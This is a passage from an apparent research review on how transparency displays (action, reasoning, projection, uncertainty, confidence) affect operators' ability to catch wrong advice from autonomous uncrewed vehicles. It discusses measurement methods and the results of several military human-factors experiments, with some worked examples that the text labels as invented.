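A reliable agent makes few errors, so an evaluator has few chances to measure how often operators reject wrong advice. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw 50 missions with each type of display, and the advice was wrong in only 10 of them. Even with 20 wrong recommendations, an operator whose true rate of rejecting wrong advice is 60% will often score anywhere from 50% to 70% by chance.

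The fall from 0.60 to 0.55 in the invented example is therefore hard to detect. If decisions are independent, an evaluator needs about 1,500 wrong recommendations per display, or 75 operators who each see 20, to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fewer are needed if the same people use both displays, because each person's results can then be compared across the two. A study of a dozen pilots that finds "no difference" in correct rejections may have been too small to detect one.

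The evaluator can make the agent fail more often than it would in service, but operators who see many errors may become more watchful than they would be on a real mission. The errors also need to vary. In one-tenth of the cases where the Recommender was right, Tatasciore and colleagues put a mistake in its calculations that was too small to change the recommendation. To do well, participants therefore had to work out whether a mistake mattered instead of rejecting every plan in which they spotted one.

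### Time and workload

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated decision times from correct decisions only, which stops careless answers from making a display look fast. For a veto display, the times of wrong acceptances are also worth reporting, since very quick ones suggest that people skipped the explanation. The average can also mislead when there is a deadline. If pilots take five seconds on average but one in six needs more than eight, an agent that waits only eight seconds will often act before the pilot has decided.

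The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually after a block of trials. Tatasciore and colleagues weighted the six ratings by how much each contributed to the person's workload. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues averaged the ratings without weighting them in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Scores from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

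The separate ratings can be more informative than the total. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes one in which transparency raised the total mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical work. Shorter text might solve that problem without removing any layer.

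A single workload question is quicker than the NASA-TLX and can catch brief peaks. In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues mixed the two fixed displays within one block and used the NASA-TLX only at the end, so they could not tell which display had caused the workload. In a second experiment, they gave people five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10.

Workload ratings and performance don't always agree. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a set of cockpit-like tasks, with and without a panel that explained the automation. Average NASA-TLX workload ratings stayed between 59.9 and 62.2 in all four conditions, but a multitasking score differed sharply between the displays. Vogl and colleagues write that multitasking was worse with the explanatory panel, but the averages in their table, read by their own scoring rule, indicate that it was better.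 The experiment is good evidence that ratings can miss a difference, but it isn't good evidence of which display was better.

### Situation awareness, gaze and physiology

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows in the middle of a task. The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the display and asks questions at each of Endsley's three levels. For Wingman Two, the questions might ask where the aircraft is, why it is leaving its patrol and when it will return. A freeze during the eight-second decision would make the decision time invalid, so SAGAT questions and timed decisions belong in separate trials.

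The choice of questions affects the result. If the display states the agent's reason, people who have just read it will do better when asked for that reason. A question about whether another flight is already dealing with the radar is a better test, because it shows whether the pilot still knows what is going on outside the display.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which asks operators to rate their own awareness, is easier to use. But van de Merwe and colleagues report a study in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

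Eye tracking shows whether an operator looked at an explanation and what else they checked. Chen and colleagues proposed counting the sources an operator consults as a measure separate from whether the operator follows the agent. A record of acceptances alone would not distinguish a pilot who reads the explanation and checks the radar picture before accepting from one who accepts at once.

Long looks are harder to interpret. Vogl and colleagues took time spent watching an automated task as a sign of distrust, while van de Merwe and colleagues interpret longer fixations as a sign of more information processing. A long look may also be sensible checking of an agent that makes mistakes. Pupil size is also ambiguous, because pupils widen in dim light as well as with mental effort. Vogl and colleagues therefore took resting measurements with each display on the screen to allow for its brightness.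 They also recorded heart rhythm. These physiological measures don't interrupt the pilot, and they are most useful for finding moments of strain that a rating at the end would miss.

### Why trust comes last

A trust rating alone can't show whether a pilot's trust is calibrated, because it doesn't measure how well the agent performs. Even when the evaluator knows the agent's reliability, the scale doesn't specify which rating matches it.

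An overall rating of the agent also can't show whether people doubt the recommendations that are wrong. Two pilots may both rate the agent 5 out of 7, even if one rejects its bad recommendations and the other its good ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, cite recent evidence that trust measures do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with a single overall self-report.

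Trust ratings are more useful if the evaluator varies the agent's reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical test as changing how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. If the agent gets worse and trust stays the same, the display has failed to reveal the change. The evaluator can also ask pilots how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. Of the recommendations they rate at 80 per cent, about 80 in 100 should be right.

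*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) recorded trust alongside behaviour and asked people to flag errors in the AI's reasoning, because stated trust does not reliably predict what people do. Asking about trust after the decisions is safest, since the question itself may make people more suspicious. Continuous trust ratings, which researchers have tried in an F-16 simulator, show when trust changes but give the pilot another task.

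### Layers that no experiment tests alone

Even with good measurements, a designer can't tell which layer to include if the displays in the experiment differ in too many ways. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed added information cumulatively. A typical one compares action alone, action with reasoning, and action with reasoning and projection. When the display with all three layers does best, the cause could be the projection, its combination with the reasoning, or the greater amount of information. When Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early studies in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, no one had yet tested action and projection without reasoning.

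Researchers have also included different information at the same transparency level. Bhaskara sorted the displays in those studies into low, medium and high transparency. The medium displays all added some form of reasoning, but the high ones had less in common.

| Experiment | What the "high" display added |
|---|---|
| First IMPACT experiment | The agent's uncertainty |
| Second IMPACT experiment | The predicted success of each plan |
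| Autonomous Squad Member | The predicted loss of resources |
| Route planning for a convoy | The time when the agent received its information |
| Route planning for a team of soldiers | The effect of each route on total resources |

The second IMPACT experiment and the Autonomous Squad Member experiment also had a "very high" display, which added information about uncertainty. Participants in the first IMPACT experiment trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw its reasoning and uncertainty than when they saw only the basic plan. With the Autonomous Squad Member, predicted outcomes raised trust, but the version that added uncertainty had no significant advantage over the simpler displays. Concluding from both experiments that "high transparency increases trust" would combine the effects of different information.

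Experiments also differ in what they show at the lower transparency levels. Tatasciore and colleagues' low-transparency display showed the importance the agent assigned to each vehicle's capabilities. In the second IMPACT experiment, similar information counted as reasoning and appeared only at the medium level. If adding reasoning seems to make little difference in one experiment, the basic display may already have included some of it.

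### How a factorial design separates the layers

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors it varies. Vogl and colleagues used one to combine two display types with two ways of handing over control. For the SAT layers, the evaluator would always show the action and switch reasoning and projection on or off separately, which gives four displays. The sensitivities in this table are invented values for a test without a deadline, and the reading times are those of Wingman Two's worded message.

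| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | d′ = 1.0 (1.5 seconds) | d′ = 1.4 (4 seconds) |
| **With reasoning** | d′ = 1.4 (6.5 seconds) | d′ = 1.5 (9 seconds) |

Projection without reasoning is just as useful as reasoning without projection, and takes 2.5 seconds less to read. This would not show up in a cumulative experiment, which would omit the display with projection but no reasoning. In its results, reasoning would add 0.4 to sensitivity and projection would then add only 0.1, so a designer might reasonably drop the projection. The two layers overlap, so whichever one comes second seems to add little. For a pilot with eight seconds, action and projection would be the best choice.

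The evaluator can test uncertainty in the same experiment. A display can't show a forecast's uncertainty without showing the forecast, so projection would have three settings: none, a best estimate, and an estimate with a range. Combining these with reasoning on or off gives six displays. Different groups of operators should see the displays in different orders, because people improve with practice. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, correct acceptances rose in later blocks whichever display people used.

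Even a factorial design doesn't fully separate the kind of information from the amount. Wingman Two's reasoning has twice as many words as its projection, so a poor result for reasoning might only mean the text was too long. The evaluator could check this by adding a version with the reasoning cut to ten words.

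## Showing the agent's action and adding its reasoning

Almost every experiment on the SAT layers keeps the agent's action on the screen, because an operator who can't see what the agent proposes has nothing to accept or reject. In the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, even the least transparent displays gave a basic plan or some basic information about the situation, such as "Change to convoy path recommended" or "A1 sector search on friendly boat". Researchers then measured the effect of adding more information. Hardly anyone has tested the effect of removing the action, so the evidence for the action layer is mostly indirect.

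### What belongs in the action layer

A pilot needs to know the agent's state, its goal, the action it proposes and who has authority over that action. The table shows each of these for Wingman Two.

| Item | For Wingman Two | Likely mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State | On patrol, fuel for 50 minutes | The pilot allows a trip that the aircraft can't finish |
| Goal | Protect the surveillance aircraft | The pilot can't tell a short detour from a new mission |
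| Proposed action | Leave patrol to investigate radar emission | The pilot finds out only when the aircraft turns |
| Authority | Goes in eight seconds unless vetoed | The pilot waits for a request for approval that never comes |

The Army's 2014 model covers the first three items. Authority comes from Lyons's teamwork model, and it needs its own place on the display because it can change during a mission. In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) hold that people keep ultimate control of every combat system, but describe cases where the agent has to act first. A vehicle may avoid a collision without asking permission. When a missile is approaching, an operator can override the defence system up to a critical moment, after which the system acts automatically. A pilot couldn't tell from a fixed label such as "semi-autonomous" which rule applies now.

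Agents also differ in what they do when the operator doesn't answer. In an Army experiment with a simulated convoy, the vehicles kept to their original route if the operator had not acknowledged a suggested detour within 15 seconds. Wingman Two goes ahead without an answer, so a pilot used to the convoy's rule would especially need the "Goes unless vetoed" label.

Some of this information is compulsory for armed aircraft. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, quoted by Barnes and colleagues, requires the interface of an autonomous weapon to "provide traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers don't need an experiment to justify including these, though experiments could help them decide how to present them.

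### Hidden automation in nuclear control rooms

The closest thing to a direct test of the action layer comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a whole plant. The studies tested the principle that operators should be able to see directly the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals and effects. This principle is close to the action layer and has little to do with why the automation selects one action over another.

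The first two studies dealt with automation, such as controllers, protections and interlocks, that acts on single components. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, for example by stopping a pump from starting while a valve is shut. Making this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance.

Uncrewed aircraft have similar automation. For example, a pilot might order a wingman down to 500 feet, but a built-in limit stops it at 1,000. If the display shows the limit, the pilot immediately understands why the wingman stopped; otherwise, the pilot may suspect a broken radio link and waste time repeating the order.

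In the third study, an agent carried out the plant's procedures, the step-by-step instructions that crews normally follow themselves, and dedicated displays showed its work. This time the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson caution designers against assuming that what works for a component will work for an agent.

A wingman that replans its own mission is more like the procedure agent than an interlock, so their warning is relevant here, though it is hard to say how relevant. The third study changed the automation's job and also gave it its own displays, which may simply have been less useful. A lack of benefit does not mean that the information did harm. Pilots still need to know what the agent is about to do and whether they can stop it, but the nuclear studies give reason to doubt that a status panel will make them much better at judging its plans.

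### The base-defence experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides more direct evidence about reasoning, from an experiment in the IMPACT project. Participants had to defend a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Before each mission, they watched the vehicles' positions and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered for the task. The agent then offered two plans and recommended plan A. Plan A was the right choice in five out of eight missions. In the other three, plan B was better because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, that the agent had not taken into account.

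Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays:

- **Action:** the basic plan alone.
- **Action and reasoning:** the plan with a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The size and colour of the chart's wedges showed factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities.
- **Action, reasoning and uncertainty:** the same display with see-through wedges and icons where the agent was unsure, and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

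The first two columns below come from Bhaskara's account of the results. The others are approximate because they are calculated from those group averages, using the formulas for accuracy, sensitivity and bias.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Action and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
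| Action, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Showing the agent's reasoning accounted for 11 of the 13 points gained in correct acceptance, but only 12 of the 26 gained in correct rejection. Once people could see the reasoning, they seldom rejected a good plan, and adding information about uncertainty helped little. They still accepted a third of the bad plans, and the uncertainty information helped them reject considerably more of these.

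When shown the agent's action alone, participants did only slightly better than if they had accepted plan A every time, which would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions. Adding the agent's reasoning nearly doubled their sensitivity and hardly changed their bias. This means they became better at telling good plans from bad, whereas the more transparent display in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment mainly made people more willing to accept.

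Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or in workload, which they measured by ratings and objectively. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, describes an earlier experiment, from 2014, in which Tove Helldin had people classify targets with no aid, with the aid's proposed answer, or with the answer and its reasons. Performance improved with transparency, but decisions took longer and workload rose. The display with reasons held far more information than the others, and participants said more training would have made them faster. Whether showing reasons slows decisions and raises workload therefore probably depends on how compactly the designer presents them and how well people know the display.

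The IMPACT result also has weaknesses. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so one decision changed their rejection rate by 33 percentage points. Chan also objects that participants had to choose one of the two plans even if they disliked both, and could not modify either. Because there were only two plans, participants who rejected a wrong recommendation could not then choose another bad plan. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues doesn't help settle what reasoning adds, because all its displays included reasoning.

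### The convoy experiments

In the IMPACT experiment, a chart and a text box showed the agent's reasons. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested much shorter reasons in a busier task. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles, two of them uncrewed, through a simulated town while reading messages from command, answering questions about the situation and watching camera feeds for threats. When trouble appeared on the route, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour.

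RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each person over three half-hour missions, and 12 of them were right. In the other six cases, messages from command gave participants what they needed to see that the convoy should keep to its original route. Sixty people with an average age of 21 completed the first experiment, 20 with each version of RoboLeader's message. (Wright and colleagues had recruited 76, but lost some to faulty equipment and three who fell asleep.)

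| RoboLeader's message | Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | Wrong detours rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 46% |
| With a reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog" | 1.14 | 81% |
| With the reason and its age, such as "Time of Report: 1 [h]" | 2.65 | 56% |

Adding a reason of about five words cut acceptances of wrong detours by almost two-thirds. The group without the reason did no better than chance on the wrong detours, and it included six of the eight people who accepted all six. Bhaskara adds that the three groups did not differ in how often they rejected good detours.

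According to Bhaskara, the group that saw RoboLeader's reason but not the age of the report behind it trusted the agent least of the three groups and rated it least usable. The group that also saw the report's age trusted it most but accepted more than twice as many wrong detours, so an evaluator who chose between these two displays by questionnaire would have picked the worse one.

#### Why the extra line did harm

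Wright and colleagues use "complacent behavior" to mean accepting a suggestion that the operator should have rejected. They had predicted that showing some of the agent's reasoning would reduce this behavior and that showing more would bring it back by overloading operators. Overload is a doubtful explanation, because the extra line was only a few words long and *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, found that access to the agent's reasoning did not increase workload.

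Wright's other explanation, ambiguity, fits better. A six-hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has lifted, or only that nobody has been back to look. The experimenters had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so anyone who couldn't decide what the report's age meant had a good reason to accept the detour as the safe choice. This is still a guess about what participants were thinking, because no group saw an extra line of the same length with a clear meaning.

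The age of a report can matter a great deal, for example when a wingman plans its route from an old weather forecast. Designers should therefore show what the age implies. A pilot can act on "Fog reported 4 hours ago; command reported clear 10 minutes ago", although it takes longer to read than "Time of Report: 4 [h]".

Among people who accepted a wrong detour, those who saw only the reason took 6.1 seconds on average to decide, against 8.0 seconds for those who saw no reason. Wright and colleagues suggest that the faster group may have deliberated less. People in that group may have accepted "dense fog" as a good enough reason and stopped thinking. However, only 11 people in the group with the short reason made such errors, and the overall averages in the same table, between 3 and 4 seconds, don't fit the separate figures. The difference is worth following up, but it is weak evidence.

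#### When operators knew more

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacent acceptance. Participants rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions than in the first experiment, whichever message they saw, and reported less trust in it. Seeing the reasons did lower their mental demand and leave them more satisfied with their own performance. Showing the report's age was again associated with worse performance and quicker decisions. Individual traits such as spatial ability now seemed to matter more than access to the agent's reasoning.

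Wright also compared the two experiments. The fuller map made no difference to complacent acceptance among people who saw the reason without its age. It helped mainly when the message gave no reason or an ambiguous one. The short reason and the fuller map seem to have provided some of the same benefit, so an operator who had one gained less from the other.

A fighter pilot is therefore likely to benefit most from a wingman's reasoning when the wingman is in an area the pilot knows little about. If Wingman Two is reacting to a radar that already appears on the fighter's own instruments, its explanation may add almost nothing.

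### Reasons without a recommendation

If people accept bad recommendations too easily, a designer could drop the recommendation and show only the facts behind it. Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Their participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. Different groups saw no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and everyone worked both with and without recommendations. The information and the recommendations were both sometimes inaccurate.

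Operators were slower and less accurate without recommendations. The extra information made decisions faster and reduced workload, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when the agent also gave a recommendation. This is some of the best evidence for showing the agent's proposed action, because the experiment removed that action and left operators with the same decision to make.

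People who received the recommendations were worse at telling accurate system information from inaccurate information. Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the extra information more closely when they had to decide for themselves.

Closer scrutiny did not lead to better choices; spotting a false fact is a different task from choosing a vehicle. Someone who notices a wrong fuel figure still has to compare all the vehicles on speed, sensors and range. If they start from a recommendation, they only have to ask whether the wrong figure changes which vehicle is best. For a pilot with only seconds to decide, this narrower question is better, even though it makes some errors easier to miss.

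Until then, as Gegoff and colleagues point out, experimenters had usually supplied the extra information together with a recommendation. The IMPACT and convoy experiments did this, as did most of the Australian series comparing low and high transparency. Their results therefore show how reasons affect someone's judgment of a recommendation, but not whether the same facts would help a pilot make a plan from scratch.

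### Reasons that a pilot can check

A reason helps because it is easier to check than the recommendation it supports. "Change to convoy path recommended" is hard to judge alone. If the agent adds "Dense fog," the operator knows which of many messages to compare it with, and can spot the mistake if command has just reported that the fog has cleared.

The 2016 and 2017 experiments were well suited to this kind of checking. In both, information that participants had received from elsewhere made the agent's answer wrong. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information in the IMPACT experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was not. Participants could find every error by comparing the agent's reasons with the messages.

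Real agents will also make errors that the pilot cannot catch by comparison. If Wingman Two's sensor mistakes a fishing boat for a missile launcher, the explanation "Missile launcher detected" will be as wrong as the plan it supports. If no other sensor is in range of the boat, the pilot cannot discover the error, and the explanation may make the plan more convincing. Chan cites a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which explaining why an agent acted made people more willing to accept what it did, which is an improvement only if the agent was right.

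Showing reasons can help or hinder a pilot in catching wrong proposals, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong proposals, and a pilot who sees no reasons rejects 8 of them out of general caution. When the display shows reasons, the pilot rejects 90 per cent of the wrong proposals whose reason conflicts with something else in the cockpit, but only 20 per cent of the rest, because a reason that nothing contradicts is reassuring.

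| Wrong proposals whose reason the pilot can check | Rejected without reasons | Rejected with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 of 20 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 of 20 | 8 | 6.8 |

With these figures, showing the agent's reasons does harm once the pilot can check fewer than about 6 of the 20. The IMPACT and convoy experiments correspond to the first row, so they probably show the effect of reasoning at its most favorable. The true rates for a pilot and a wingman are unknown and would change with the mission and the software.

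An agent's reasons can also reveal that it is weak. Barnes and colleagues describe preliminary results from Wang and colleagues, whose simulated robot explained its decisions in text. Participants who understood the basis of a decision relied on the robot more appropriately, even when it was not very capable. The benefit came from understanding the decision, which an explanation that merely sounds sensible may not provide.

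A designer can apply this before running any experiment by listing the ways the agent is known to fail and, for each, what the pilot could check the agent's reason against. For "Missile radar, not on map", the pilot could check the fighter's own radar warning receiver, which detects radar signals that reach the aircraft, or a report from a different flight. A radar symbol on the pilot's map doesn't count if it came from Wingman Two's report, because the pilot would be checking the agent against itself. The display should mark the source of each item. If nothing else confirms the reason, the display can show "No other source", which takes less than a second to read, so that the pilot knows the explanation comes only from the wingman.

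Designers can explain part of the agent's reasoning before the flight, as Lyons suggested. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, and told them in the instructions which features of the situation the aid used. People then followed the aid more and performed better. Pilots could learn in the same way which factors a wingman weighs and which it ignores. A pilot who knows that the agent ignores radio reports from other flights knows to check those reports when it proposes to chase a radar.

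## Adding projected outcomes and uncertainty

A pilot who knows why Wingman Two proposes to leave its patrol still has to judge the trip's downsides and whether it will succeed. The projection layer is meant to help with this by providing forecasts, probabilities and uncertainty. Experimenters have often added two of these to a display together, but they are worth separating because a pilot uses each one differently.

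### Forecasts, probabilities and gaps in knowledge

| Kind of information | For Wingman Two | What the pilot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | "Patrol area uncovered for 9–14 minutes" | Compare the result with what the mission needs |
| Probability of success | "70% likely to locate radar" | Weigh the possible gain against the cost |
| What the agent does not know | "Radar may have moved" | Supply the missing fact, or look for it |

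A predicted outcome is useful even to a pilot who fully believes it. For example, a pilot who knows that the surveillance aircraft will arrive during the gap can veto the trip.

A probability of success helps the pilot decide whether the trip is worthwhile. A 70 per cent chance of finding the radar might justify a gap in the patrol if a strike force is due to fly past, but not on a quiet day. The figure is little help in judging whether Wingman Two is the right aircraft to send. If Wingman One would have an 85 per cent chance with the same drawbacks, the agent has given bad advice. Conversely, a plan with a 30 per cent chance of success may be the best one available.

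A display that shows a probability therefore has to make clear whether it is the chance that the plan will work or the chance that the agent has recommended the best plan. A landing planner described below showed pilots the first kind, as a risk value for the plan. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested the second kind, which they call confidence, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

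A statement of what the agent doesn't know shows the pilot what to check. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that it usually concerns an input to the agent's calculation, such as the weather, whereas confidence concerns the resulting advice. An operator who reads that fog may affect a vehicle's speed still has to work out whether speed matters to the choice. A confidence value spares the operator that step but hides the cause of the uncertainty, so a pilot who reads "somewhat confident" has a reason to check the advice but doesn't know which input to look at.

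### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Army researchers first tested the projection layer on the Autonomous Squad Member, the robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The students watched a map as the robot moved along a set path, and answered questions about it.

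- **Status:** four icons gave the condition of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red.
- **Status and reasoning:** the map also had coloured zones for shelling, radio conditions and terrain. Red zones were hazards and green ones helped the robot.
- **Status, reasoning and projection:** a second set of icons gave the predicted condition of the same four resources at the end of the route, and fainter zones marked places where the robot was unsure.

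| | Status | With reasoning | With reasoning and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that all groups could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before and after (maximum 77) | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The displays had no significant effect on workload or usability. A combined analysis of the four questions did find a difference between the groups, but follow-up comparisons did not identify which display was responsible. The groups with and without projection also did not differ when Boyce and colleagues compared them on a longer list of questions. Trust rose only in the group with reasoning, and the statistical evidence for that was borderline. On another scale, the change in trust did not differ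 between displays. Because each group had so few people, the researchers thought the experiment would serve better as a pilot study.

The projection also had little chance to help, because none of the eight questions was about what would happen next. Students had to say, for example, which resources were green, which hazard the robot had last gone through, or why a resource had fallen.

In the group with projection, 12 of the 15 students named the icons for the robot's current status as useful, and none named the predicted icons or the uncertain zones. Only three named the coloured zones, compared with 11 in the group with reasoning alone. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the predictions look less like the current status. A pilot who has to compare two near-identical rows of icons to find the forecast may ignore it, along with some of the information the display already showed.

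#### The later experiment

*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) reported a later, better test, which used the robot's at-a-glance panel of icons. It compared four displays: action alone; action and reasoning; action, reasoning and predicted outcomes; and all three with uncertainty added. Every participant used all four. At each obstacle, participants answered SAGAT questions testing their situation awareness, and this time some were about the future.

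*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) describes a matching design, in which 60 people watched the robot while also looking out for threats. The designs and results are so similar that the two publications probably describe the same experiment, which would make them one piece of evidence.

| Measure | Adding predicted outcomes | Then adding uncertainty |
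|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant change | No significant change |
| Comprehension of the robot's reasoning | Better than with reasoning alone | No further gain |
| Projection of its future state | Better than with either simpler display | No further gain |
| Trust | Higher than with either simpler display | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Workload | No significant change | No significant change |

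The gains were moderate. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension and 10 per cent of the variation in trust.

The better answers about the future are unsurprising, because the panel showed a forecast and participants were asked for one. They couldn't read the answers to comprehension questions off the screen as directly, but a forecast may also help explain a choice. Someone who sees that the robot is predicted to lose time but no energy can guess that it is trying to save energy. However, Bhaskara notes that comprehension differed significantly only between the two displays that showed reasoning, one with predictions and one without. The basic display did not differ reliably from either. The forecast may therefore have partly made up for a reasoning icon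 that was hard to interpret.

Selkowitz and colleagues found signs of more cognitive processing with the fuller displays, so people may have worked harder even though their workload ratings did not change.

Participants in the two squad-robot experiments did not accept or reject plans, so the results show what they knew about the robot but not whether they would have stopped it from doing something wrong. The lack of a decision may also explain why the faded squares for uncertainty added nothing. Whether the robot was certain to lose energy or only might made no practical difference to participants. For a pilot waiting for an escort to return, that kind of difference could determine whether to accept a plan.

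### Predictions and uncertainty in the base-defence task

Participants did have to make decisions in the second IMPACT experiment, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020). It used the same base-defence task as the first, and the agent was again wrong in three of eight missions.

Accounts of the three displays differ. According to both Bhaskara and the Army researchers' 2018 paper, all three included reasoning; one also showed each plan's predicted success, and the fullest showed both predictions and uncertainty. The summary of the 2020 article instead lists a basic display, one with reasoning, and one with reasoning and uncertainty. The description here follows the earlier accounts, which agree with each other and give examples of what the screen showed.

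Participants accepted more correct plans and rejected more wrong ones with the fullest display than with reasoning alone. They also took longer, which Stowers and colleagues attributed to the extra reading, but their workload ratings did not rise significantly. Because the fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Uncertainty is the more likely cause, because it had increased correct rejections in the first experiment, where the display did not separately forecast each plan's success.

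Participants rated the display that helped them most as the least usable of the three. They gave the highest usability rating to the display that showed predictions without uncertainty. They also trusted the agent's suggestions most when it showed no uncertainty.

The wording of the uncertainty may have mattered. Each statement told the operator what was uncertain, such as how long a search would take, and what assumption the agent had made in order to plan, such as "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." An operator who has just read a message about poor visibility can see that this assumption is doubtful. The squad robot's faded squares showed how much might go wrong but gave people no assumption to check.

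The full statement about the search is 19 words long and would take a pilot nearly five seconds to read. Participants at desks had time to read it. For a pilot with eight seconds, the assumption is the part to keep, because it implies the uncertainty. "Assumes radar stays on" takes one second to read, and a pilot whose own warning receiver has just gone quiet knows at once that the plan's assumption is false.

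### When more information made judgement worse

Extra information does not always help people who manage uncrewed vehicles. In *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2021), Bhaskara and colleagues found that greater transparency made people more inclined to accept the automation's advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency also reduced correct rejections and, unusually, made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

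Some invented figures show how this differs from a change in bias. Suppose operators with a simple display accept 85 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, so d′ is 1.56. With a fuller display, they accept 88 per cent of right advice and 45 per cent of wrong advice. They look more willing to cooperate with the agent, but d′ has fallen to 1.30. Telling them to be more cautious would reduce misuse, but they would reject more right advice than they did with the simple display.

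Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people don't always process the added information well enough to use it to check the advice. Forecasts seem especially likely to cause this problem. If Wingman Two has the wrong wind speed, the clock face will still show a precise return time, with no sign of the error. A pilot who takes that precision as a sign of careful work will be more likely to accept the advice.

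The base-defence experiments may have avoided this problem because participants could check the agent against their messages, and the uncertainty statements could show them which message to check. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

### A confidence value for each recommendation

A confidence value seems to avoid the problem of having to check every recommendation, because the agent marks the ones that need checking. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by having 131 undergraduates each choose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. This time the Recommender was right in 75 per cent of missions. It labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for 67 of the students and gave the other 64 no label.

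The experimenters told students that "highly" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat" meant 60 per cent, and the recommendations were right at those rates. In every 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labelled "highly", and 45 of those were right. The other 50 were labelled "somewhat", and 30 of those were right, so 20 of the 25 errors came with the "somewhat" label.

| | No confidence value | With a value, all missions | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
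|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias, c | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.3 seconds | 11.1 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Overall, the confidence value made no significant difference to any measure, including trust and usability. But the students did pay attention to it. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. They also took 1.7 seconds longer to make correct decisions and rated their workload slightly higher.

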